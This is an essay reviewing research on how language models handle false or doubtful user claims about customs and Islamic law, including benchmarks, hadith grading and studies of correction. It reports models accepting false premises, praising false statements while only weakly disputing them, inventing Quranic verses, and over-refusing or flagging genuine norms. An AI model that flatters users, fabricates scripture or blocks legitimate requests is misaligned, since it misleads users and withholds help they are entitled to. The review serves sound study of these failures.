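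DeepSeek R1 answered most of the direct questions correctly, yet it accepted 61 per cent of the false premises. Grok-4 was perhaps slightly more accurate on the direct questions and accepted 25 per cent. Lack of knowledge probably explains much of Llama 3.1 8B's result, since it answered at most a third of the direct questions correctly. Lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for DeepSeek R1's result unless the false premises happened to involve the books on which it was least accurate.

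This fits the experiments by Arif and colleagues, whose models became easier to mislead when trained only on correct norms. But those experiments aren't a perfect test of the proposal either, because the models learned from a few thousand short answers in which following the prompt was always right. Books of Islamic law frequently set out one jurist's opinion and then another's, so a model trained on thousands of them might learn something about disputing rulings as well as the rulings themselves. A fair experiment would train one copy of a model on these books alone and another on the books plus examples of corrected premises, then test both on true and false premises.

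The case for more knowledge is stronger when the claim depends on exact conditions. Religious permissions usually come with conditions, such as the number of witnesses at a wedding, and the models were bad at listing them. The best result on that task was 56 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on explaining the reason behind a ruling. A model may therefore explain convincingly why Islamic law requires witnesses and still not notice that the user has given twice the required number.

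### Forged hadith

IslamicMMLU is larger, with 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, and covers the Quran and hadith as well as law. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models on it in early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score, at 93.8 per cent.

About a thousand of the questions give a hadith and ask for its grade. A model has to do something similar when a user defends a claim by quoting the Prophet. Gemini 3 Flash again did best, with 82.9 per cent. GPT-5 got 76.1 per cent and DeepSeek v3.2 only 40.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

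Being able to complete a hadith doesn't seem to help a system much with grading it. Fanar-Sadiq, an Arabic system that retrieves Islamic sources, supplied the missing word in 97.6 per cent of the hadith in another task, the best result of any system, but it graded only 47.4 per cent correctly. A system like that could complete a user's quotation correctly and still misjudge whether scholars accept it.

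Even the 82.9 per cent may overstate Gemini's ability to grade hadith, because Abdelaal and colleagues took the test's "fabricated" hadith from a set of Arabic poems, not from forgeries. The fourth option in their published sample question is "not a hadith". The poems weren't written to pass as the words of the Prophet, so their style may give them away. If the four grades were equally common and Gemini identified every poem, it would have graded about 77 per cent of the real hadith correctly, and the test wouldn't measure how well it detects a convincing forgery.

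Real examples of fabricated hadith are easy to find. For *Fabricating Holiness*, Fawzi, Ross and Magdy (2025) searched Twitter for 2,452 hadith that Islamic websites list as fabricated, and found 25,809 tweets matching 269 of them. Only 118 replies to those tweets used a phrase such as "fabricated hadith" or "a lie about the prophet". Some of the tweets were probably false matches or warnings, and people can object in other words, but fabricated hadith seem to circulate with very little visible correction.

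If a forged hadith appears thousands of times in the training text without a warning, a language model may recognise it as readily as an authentic one. Whether the model recognises a saying would then be a poor guide to whether it is forged. The study is about Twitter users and didn't test any models, but its list of forgeries would be a better source of fabricated items than poems. A test could compare the widely shared forgeries with those that nobody shares.

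Anyone designing such a test would have to state whose grades it uses. Fawzi and colleagues asked a Shia scholar to assess 62 of the most common forgeries in their data, all of which count as fabricated by Sunni standards. He considered 15 acceptable. Sunni and Shia scholars trust different narrators and different collections, so a model that tells a Shia user that one of those 15 is a forgery is applying the Sunni standard as if it were universal.

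A rule can be valid even if a hadith cited for it is forged, because a Quranic verse or another hadith may support the same rule. A model that detects the forgery has therefore removed only one reason to believe the claim. Similarly, a custom can be real even if its supposed history is false.

### Scripture that models invent

Models can also make up scripture themselves. Ziani (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, cites a study of inheritance law by Bouchekif and colleagues in which some models, mostly open-source ones, made up Quranic verses to justify their answers. If a model agrees with a user's false claim about Islam and adds a verse that doesn't exist, the user has more apparent evidence for the claim than before. This is similar to Llama's invented reason for Spanish handshakes, but it may do more harm because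 the made-up verse appears to have the authority of the Quran.

IslamicMMLU tests something similar on a small scale. It asks for the text of a verse by number, and in some questions the chapter has no such verse. Chapter 18 has 110 verses, for example, so the right option for verse 115 would be "No verse at this position". IslamicMMLU doesn't score these questions separately, but Gemini 3 Flash got 99.1 per cent of all 1,066 verse questions right, so it can have missed at most ten of them. DeepSeek v3.2 got 41.5 per cent, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, got 26.6 per cent, which is about what guessing would give.

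These questions list "no such verse" as an option, which a real user wouldn't do. They also test for verse numbers that don't exist, whereas the models in the inheritance study invented wording. Good software could catch most invented wording by comparing each quotation with the 6,236 real verses. It would miss real verses that a model attributes to the wrong speaker or cites for claims they don't support.

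Ziani trained a model based on Google's Gemma-4-12B to catch errors of this broader kind. The training data contained tens of thousands of correct and incorrect answers, including 5,000 quotations with words changed, added or removed. In a test on 600 Arabic answers about Islam, the model correctly judged whether an answer contained a false statement 93.5 per cent of the time. The score may be too high, since some of the training data came from the same collection as the test.

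The model accepted an answer that attributed a prayer to the prophet Hud, although the Quran attributes it to the prophet Shu'ayb. The error sounds plausible because both prophets' people rejected them. The model also correctly rejected the claim that Anas ibn Malik was the last of the Prophet's companions to die, but then chose him when it had to pick the true answer from six options. A model can apparently detect that a religious claim is false without being able to identify the right answer, so its correction could also be false.

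Ziani also found correct answers that didn't match the answer key. Asked which verse makes fasting a duty, one model gave verse 185 of the Quran's second chapter, while the key listed verse 183. Both verses command fasting. Written sources make religious claims easier to check, but an answer key can still omit answers that the religion supports.

### One school's permission and the whole religion

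The hardest false claims to catch are probably exaggerated permissions. In one of IslamicMMLU's sample questions, a woman who has been married before wants to marry again without a guardian, usually a male relative who acts for the bride. The Hanafi school considers the marriage valid, though the guardian may object. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools don't. A single permission can therefore produce three different claims:

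- "The Hanafi school lets a previously married woman marry without a guardian" states a genuine norm.
- "The Maliki school lets a previously married woman marry without a guardian" misattributes it.
- "Islam lets a previously married woman marry without a guardian" exaggerates it.

A user could cite a respected book in support of the exaggerated version, and a model that checks only whether some Islamic authority permits the marriage will accept it. But a woman who follows the Maliki school and acts on the advice would not be married by the standards of her own school. "Islam forbids it" is also an exaggeration, although three of the four schools would agree with it.

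Neither benchmark tests claims like the third one, but IslamicMMLU includes 820 questions about a named school's ruling, with other schools' rulings among the wrong options. Abdelaal and colleagues report that models often chose the wrong school's ruling, but don't say how often. On questions about a single school, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87 to 92 per cent, depending on the school.

As with customs, models seem to do worse without a list of options. GPT-4o scored between 76 and 84 per cent for the four schools on IslamicMMLU, which is multiple choice. Elmahjub and colleagues report that it got 46 per cent right in English and 28 per cent in Arabic on FiqhQA, an earlier test in which models write their own answers. It did better there on Hanafi rulings (56 per cent) than on Maliki ones (37 per cent). The comparison between the tests is rough because they cover different material and a language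 model wrote FiqhQA's reference answers.

Models can also introduce exaggerations of their own. IslamicMMLU has 800 questions that don't name a school and offer each school's ruling as one of the four options, so every option is correct in one school. A model without a preference would choose each school about 25 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6 per cent of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preferences remain statistically significant after allowing for the number of models tested, which is hard to reconcile with how far GPT-5.1's figure is from 25 per cent.

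The format forces models to choose one answer, and the same models might explain the disagreement if they could answer freely. But if a model tends towards one school, it may be less likely to detect when a user presents that school's ruling as the ruling of Islam. Researchers could use the 800 questions to test this by attributing each ruling once to its own school, once to another school and once to Islam as a whole. A good model would respond differently to the three versions.

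Even then, the answer key would leave out some disagreements. Jurists within a school can disagree, and one question in IslamicLegalBench is about such a disagreement. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, allowed contracts to manufacture goods only under certain conditions, while two other leading Hanafi jurists, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, allowed them more broadly. So "the Hanafi school permits it" can also be an exaggeration. All the rulings in IslamicMMLU come from one encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools, which leaves out minority opinions within each school and all Shia law. Something that all four schools permit may still not be permitted for the roughly 15 per cent of Muslims whom Abdelaal and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't cover.

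The key also has a few errors of the kind it is used to detect. Language models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions, and a professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of them. He rejected three, two of them for crediting a ruling to the wrong school.

These results shouldn't be generalized to claims about Judaism, Christianity, Hinduism or Buddhism. Religions differ in how far a claim can be checked against a fixed scripture, a central authority or named schools. Models may also treat religions differently. Abdelaal and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that models stereotyped Islam more than other faiths and refused disproportionately often to answer when it came up. A model that is more cautious about Islam might dispute a false claim about it but accept a similar claim about Buddhism.

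### What a religion teaches and what a believer holds

A user who mentions religion may be describing a personal belief rather than making a claim about doctrine. "My faith doesn't allow me to do this work" can be a true report of what the user believes even if most members of the same faith would do the work. Some courts protect such beliefs without requiring proof that the religion teaches them.

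In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who left his job after his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. Another Jehovah's Witness at the factory saw nothing wrong with the work, but the Court ruled for Thomas. It held that the constitution protects religious beliefs even when not all members of the religion share them, and that judges should not decide which of two believers has read scripture correctly.

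The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in *Syndicat Northcrest v. Amselem* (2004). Orthodox Jews who owned flats in a Montreal building wanted to put up succahs (temporary huts for the festival of Sukkot) on their balconies. The building's rules didn't allow it, and the two sides disagreed over whether Jewish law required each family to have its own hut. The majority decided that the owners had to show they sincerely believed the practice was connected to their religion, but didn't have to show that a rabbi would call it a duty.

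Neither court found that the belief was correct doctrine, and a model shouldn't infer that it was. Suppose Thomas asks an assistant to help him write to his manager about the turrets. His letter only needs to state his own belief, so a reply explaining that other Jehovah's Witnesses do such work would be irrelevant. Now suppose the manager writes, "Jehovah's Witnesses are allowed to make tank parts, so how do I tell an employee that he has no reason to refuse?" This claim about what a religion permits presents one colleague's view as the view of the whole faith, and the manager wants to use it against an employee who disagrees.

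A checker that looks only at doctrine would treat these two messages much the same way. The models that Arif and colleagues trained to resist false norms made a similar mistake when they overrode hosts' personal requests for departing from local custom. A test for religious claims would need to state the same rule both as a user's own belief and as the religion's teaching. A model that understood the difference would check only the claim about the religion's teaching.

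## How a model should answer a doubtful claim

When a user's claim about a custom or a religion is doubtful, a model can follow the claim, dispute it, respond with a question about it, or give advice that works whether or not it is true. The best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm would result from wrongly accepting or rejecting it.

### When the truth of the claim matters

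A model doesn't need to check a claim when acting on it would do no harm even if it were false. For example, if a user writes that people in China wrap wedding presents in red and asks which of two shades of red paper looks better, the model can just help choose a shade.

Other acts are unacceptable whatever the custom. If a user writes that tradition obliges him to lock up his sister for refusing a marriage, the model should refuse to help and address her safety. It should not argue about whether the tradition exists, because that would suggest that locking her up would be fine if it did. The tradition might be real, since norms can be cruel, as Bicchieri's example of honour killing shows.

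The advice in these two cases doesn't depend on the custom, but a false belief can still do harm later. Someone who wrongly thinks that a whole community imprisons women may repeat the claim to others. A model that detects the error can correct it in a sentence, separately from its advice.

Detecting a false claim matters most when an act is fine if the custom is real but harmful if it isn't. A new manager in Bangkok might write that Thai employees like to be criticized in front of their colleagues, and ask how to open Monday's meeting. If the claim is false, a model that answers the question as asked will help the manager humiliate an employee.

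### How sure a model needs to be

A simple rule from decision theory covers all of these cases. Let p be the chance that the stated norm is genuine, A the cost of wrongly accepting the claim, and R the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Acting on the claim goes wrong only if the norm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Rejecting the claim goes wrong only if the norm is genuine, so its expected cost is pR. Acting on the claim is the cheaper choice when

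p > A/(A + R)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. For example, the host in Taipei believes that people tap a present three times on the table. If the custom doesn't exist, tapping gets a puzzled look. If it does, not tapping is a small slight to the guest. Suppose the slight is twice as bad as the puzzled look, so that A is 1 and R is 2. The threshold is then 1/3, so the host should tap the present even if the belief is somewhat more likely to be false than true.

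Suppose a carer writes that Islam forbids Muslims to swallow anything in daylight during Ramadan, so she will leave out a resident's midday heart tablets for the month. She asks how to record this in the notes. Her claim exaggerates a real rule, because the Quranic verse that commands the fast also exempts people who are ill. If wrongly leaving out the tablets is 200 times as bad as wrongly giving them, the model would need to be 99.5 per cent sure of the rule (a threshold of 200/201) before helping her to act on it.

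The rule also gives the right results at the extremes. In the red paper case, A is 0, so any chance that the custom is real is enough to justify helping. In the sister's case, R is 0 because refusing to help wrongs nobody, even if the tradition is real. The threshold is therefore 1, and no evidence about the tradition can raise its probability above that.

This reasoning applies to what a model should advise, not to what it should assert. A model that assigns a 40 per cent probability to the tapping custom being real can suggest it as a harmless courtesy, but it shouldn't state that Taiwanese hosts do it.

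A model can also suggest asking someone. A definite answer prevents at most the smaller of the two expected harms. If the host's and the carer's claims each have an even chance of being true, asking about the host's claim avoids a 50% chance of a puzzled look, which hardly justifies a delay. Asking about the carer's claim avoids a 50% chance of making someone break a fast that her religion required her to keep. That easily justifies a conversation with the resident, who has a right to decide about her own tablets anyway.

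### Why half of a good model's objections can be wrong

The threshold rule needs a value for p, and a model that is good at detecting false norms can still have a poor basis for one. Suppose that users state 1,000 norms, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are false. A model objects to 90 per cent of the false ones and to only 10 per cent of the genuine ones. It therefore makes 90 correct objections and 90 wrong ones, so half of its objections fall on real customs. (These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often users are right about customs.)

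The problem would probably not show up in a benchmark. If half the norms in the test were false, 90 per cent of the same model's objections would be correct. To be right as often when 90 per cent of the norms are genuine, the model could object to only about 1 per cent of the genuine ones.

With existing methods, most of a model's objections can be wrong. The cautionary instructions that Zhu and colleagues tested led models to flag 80 per cent of unsound questions, but also 41 per cent of sound ones. If 90 per cent of cancer patients' questions were sound, only about 18 per cent of the objections would be correct. Models that learn to resist false norms lose some accuracy on genuine ones, and this loss matters more than its size suggests if most users ask about genuine norms.

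A model's reply doesn't have to mention every doubt, though. The model can run its check before it writes and compare the result with the threshold. In the example, a norm that the check flags still has a 50 per cent chance of being genuine, and one that passes has a 98.8 per cent chance (810 of 820). The table applies these figures to three of the claims, with invented penalties.

| Claim | A : R | Chance needed to act on it | If the check finds it suspicious (50%) | If it passes (98.8%) |
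|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts tap presents three times | 1 : 2 | 33% | Act on it | Act on it |
| Thai staff like public criticism | 4 : 1 | 80% | Don't act on it | Act on it |
| Islam forbids the midday tablets | 200 : 1 | 99.5% | Don't act on it | Don't act on it |

The check changes the advice only for the manager in Bangkok. A better detector would change it in more cases. With this detector, a model should go along with the user on many everyday customs even when it has doubts, but it should advise the user to verify the most dangerous claims whether or not it doubts them.

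### Believing people about their own community

One position is that models should simply believe people about their own communities. Its best philosophical support is Miranda Fricker's concept of *testimonial injustice*, which she developed in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. One of her examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black. Fricker argues that, besides convicting him falsely, the jury wrongs him as someone who knows things and can tell others about them.

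Fricker excludes innocent errors from this kind of injustice, meaning mistaken doubts by a listener who has no prejudice and was just unlucky in the evidence. A model that doubts a custom because its training text never mentioned it seems closer to an innocent error, but the gaps in that text aren't random. If a model doubted 5 per cent of the genuine customs of a well-documented country and 30 per cent of those of a small community, truthful people from the small community would be disbelieved six times as often. They would face that higher rate whenever they used the model, and if the developer knew this and released it anyway, the error would be hard to call innocent.

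The case against deference is that members of a community can disagree, and a model has only the user's account. Suppose a father writes that daughters in his community hand their wages to their parents, and asks for help with a letter telling his own daughter to do so. She belongs to the community too, and might reply that the custom ended a generation ago or never applied to married women. A model that defers to the father treats his side of a family dispute as the community's rule, and does not give his daughter the credibility she is also due under Fricker's argument.

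A model can therefore defer to users most safely when they speak for themselves or when only they will bear the consequences. The father can speak with good authority about what his parents expected of him, but with much less about what his daughter owes.

### More evidence, conditional answers and requests for a source

The threshold rule amounts to demanding more evidence as the possible harm grows. But a model's estimates of harm come from the same uneven training text as its knowledge of customs, so it may rate an unfamiliar practice, such as a long fast, as more dangerous than a familiar one with the same risks, such as a crash diet. People with little-documented customs would then face a higher threshold as well as more doubt. Counting mainly injury, financial loss and damage to legal status as harm would help, because people agree more about these than about what is strange or distasteful.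 R, the harm of wrongly rejecting a true claim, also needs an honest estimate, because a model that sees no harm in wrongly rejecting a religious duty will always find caution justified.

A conditional answer avoids taking a side: "If hosts there leave presents wrapped, thank your guest and put the gift on a side table." This is often the best reply when a model lacks information about the custom, but it is evasive when the model has that information. A user who already believes that Thai staff enjoy public criticism will read "if that is the custom" as a formality and take the rest as advice. Conditional answers work better if they cover both possibilities and give the user a way to tell which one applies, such as watching what the host does with the first present of the evening.

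Asking how the user learned about a custom is more useful than asking for a source, though asking for a source seems more rigorous. Most people learned their own customs at home and have no source to cite, so asking for one favors people whose customs others have written about. Models also handle cited sources poorly, because they defer heavily to anything that looks like a guide to local customs. Anyone can say how they learned about a custom, and answers such as "my grandmother always did it", "a colleague told me last week" and "I read it on a travel site" call for different amounts of trust. The answer may also show that the norm belongs to one family, in which case the model can help with that family without making claims about the whole country.

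### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents are relevant to claims that a model can't verify. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Its section on sycophancy adds that the factual content of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. By that standard, "Do hosts in Taiwan tap a gift three times?" and "Since hosts in Taiwan tap a gift three times, which hand should I use?" should get answers with the same facts.

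OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* say that an update of 18 August 2026 clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", but they don't describe the rule. The phrase covers two kinds of premise, which matches the difference between a claim that the record contradicts and one that nobody has recorded. A good rule would treat them differently, because "that's wrong" is an honest reply only to the first. The notes also describe guidance from October 2025 on users in distress who express ungrounded beliefs. Assistants should acknowledge these users' feelings without reinforcing the inaccurate ideas. A similar approach could help when a user takes a correction about a custom as an insult to their family.

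OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec's central mechanism, a "Chain of Command" that decides whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. It doesn't settle whether a user's claim is true. A user can give the instruction "Leave the present wrapped", but no authority over the model makes the claim "Taiwanese hosts leave presents wrapped" true. OpenAI also presents the Spec as a target for its models, not a description of what they already do.

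The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution comes closer to the threshold rule. Because Claude, the company's model, usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if very few senders would do harm, and others are fine to help with even if most senders have bad intentions.

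This exercise works well for claims about the sender, such as "I'm a nurse", because they are true of some senders and false of others. It works less well for claims about a custom. If a thousand people write that Taiwanese hosts tap their presents, either all of them are right or all of them are wrong, so a model that misjudges the custom gives them all bad advice. The exercise still helps in estimating the consequences of a mistake, since the thousand hosts will have different guests and different things at stake.

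The constitution also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear, for instance by explaining what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. This covers a question about what the Ramadan fast means to Muslims, but not the carer's message, because she misstates the teaching.

### Whether users notice a correction

A correction helps only if the user notices it. *Pushback in a Haystack*, an October 2026 study in five languages, examined how models word their corrections and whether readers then change their minds. Its false statements are about academic facts taken from exam questions, not norms, so its results apply to norms only by analogy.

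The researchers asked the models directly whether each statement was true. They also put the statement into requests from a student, who wanted search terms or study resources for an exam, and from a professor, who wanted academic papers. Some versions credited the statement to a source, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research. The languages were English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and the models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

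Another model then marked the phrases in each answer that pushed back on the statement or affirmed it. *Explicit refutation* means calling the statement false. *Indirect pushback* means hedging, for instance by calling the statement an oversimplification. Affirmation includes praise ("insightful") and confirmation ("validates your finding").

Of the answers to students and professors, 65.3 per cent contained some pushback, but 29.4 per cent both pushed back and praised or confirmed the false statement. That is about 45 per cent of the answers that pushed back. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the two most often, in 60.1 per cent of its answers. The praise or confirmation usually came first. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the answers that pushed back did so only indirectly.

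To find out how readers respond to such answers, the researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. The participants believed they were judging the quality of search terms that a model had suggested to a student. Each participant read five answers of one of four types: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. They rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading the answer.

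Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved the ratings in the right direction. Even then, participants judged the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7 per cent of final ratings in English and 43.8 per cent in German. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7 and 28.6 per cent. One likely reason is that the models' answers to such requests averaged almost 47 lines, with only two or three lines of pushback.

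Among Chinese speakers, however, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly corrected beliefs. This might reflect a preference for politeness, but each group had only about 25 people if participants were split evenly. The Chinese speakers also read about different statements and were more highly educated. It would be premature to design corrections for Chinese users around this result.

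The advantage of explicit refutation may also come partly from repetition. The researchers chose real answers instead of writing their own, and the explicit ones contained several refuting phrases, while the purely indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback. A single "that is false" might therefore be less effective than these results suggest. The participants were also looking for search terms, which may have distracted them from the correction. Someone asking what to say while unwrapping a present is in a similar position, since they want the words and aren't asking whether the custom is real.

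The results suggest that honesty and effectiveness can conflict when a model answers a claim about a custom. A model can flatly refute a claim that reverses a well-documented norm. When it has never come across a custom, the honest reply is closer to "I don't know of this custom", which resembles the hedged wording that English and German readers tended to miss. A sensible compromise is to state the uncertainty directly, by opening with "I can't confirm that hosts in Taiwan do this" and leaving out praise for the user's cultural awareness. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers notice the doubt when it is worded this way.

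The researchers also tried to increase pushback against false statements by making models begin their answers with "Wait a minute". They did this because more than 95 per cent of the Qwen models' written reasoning contained the word "wait", often just before a check of what the user had said, compared with 2.7 per cent of Gemini's. They tested the phrase in English and in the language of the prompt, on a sample of 500 requests per model and language. Models objected to false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when asked directly whether a statement was true. But part of the increase came with more objections to true statements. Most claims about customs may well be true, so these false alarms could easily outnumber the extra corrections.

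### Checking against outside sources

A model with a search tool doesn't have to rely on its memory. The best evidence on how much a good source helps comes from *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge* (Hasan, Naswan and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 717 questions about Bengali culture in Bangla and English. The models answered each question once from memory and once with a passage that contained the answer, and two other models judged the responses.

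The passage helped all nine models represent more of the local perspectives on a question. In Bangla, one judge's scores for this mostly rose from 0.50–0.64 to about 0.70 or above, while the other judge's scores rose less. One judge also found that most models' answers agreed better between the two languages, but the other found no consistent improvement.

Models still replaced local details with better-known or more generic ones when they had the passages. Asked from memory for the name of the special towel made by the weavers of Jugihati, GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihati gamcha", which combines the place name with the word for towel. The real name is Buti gamcha. With the passages, GPT-5.4's rate of such substitutions on English questions rose from 43 to 60.5 per cent according to one judge, and from 69 to 84 per cent according to the other. The English rate rose for all nine models according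 to the first judge and for seven according to the second.

The substitution rate may have risen when models were given passages containing the answer because the passages closed the easier gaps in their knowledge. The rate seems to cover only questions where the model had such a gap, so the harder questions that remained could show a higher rate even if fewer answers went wrong overall. The difference between languages persisted with the passages. Substitution rates on Bangla questions stayed between 26 and 35 per cent according to the first judge, less than half the rates on English questions. Hasan and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge can't be the whole problem. A visitor who checks a Bengali custom in English may therefore get a more generic answer than a local asking in Bangla, even if the search finds the right page.

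A real search also has to find that page, which this study didn't test. *NORMCRAFT* tested a search that gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the three closest matches from a store of 2,016 short texts about norms. On one set of questions, the share of answers that mentioned a relevant norm fell from 81 per cent without the texts to 45 or 50 per cent with them, depending on the search method. On another set, it fell from 52 per cent to 51 or 49 per cent. The store came from the project's own training data, not from a reference work, so it may often have lacked the right norm.

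A particular danger when a model checks a claim is mistaking a similar custom for the one claimed. A search for tapping presents in Taiwan might return the real Chinese custom of tapping the table with the fingers to thank someone for pouring tea. A careless model could take this as confirmation because the country is nearly right and the gesture is similar. The model has to check whether the page describes the same act, by the same people, in the same situation.

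Finding a relevant page doesn't help if the page is wrong, since models tend to follow guides even when they would have answered correctly without them. Checking a second page helps only if it is independent of the first, and travel sites often repeat one another. Users may also have got the claim from the same page that the search returns, in which case the page doesn't independently support it. A model can reduce the risk by looking for different kinds of sources, such as a reference work and a discussion among people who live in the country, and by telling the user which sources it relied on and how old they are.

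Searching is least useful for customs that nobody has written down, because a custom's absence from sparse sources is only weak evidence against it. A model could truthfully report "I searched and found no evidence of this custom", but most users would take that as a much stronger denial than it is.

Some of these gaps can close. About 12 per cent of the items that Hasan and colleagues collected came from oral tradition, and once someone has transcribed a custom, a model can learn it from text like any other. Until then, the user can often ask someone who knows. The host can ask a Taiwanese colleague before the dinner, and the manager can ask an experienced member of staff how people there usually give criticism. A useful reply suggests whom to ask and what to do in the meantime, such as holding Monday's conversation in private.
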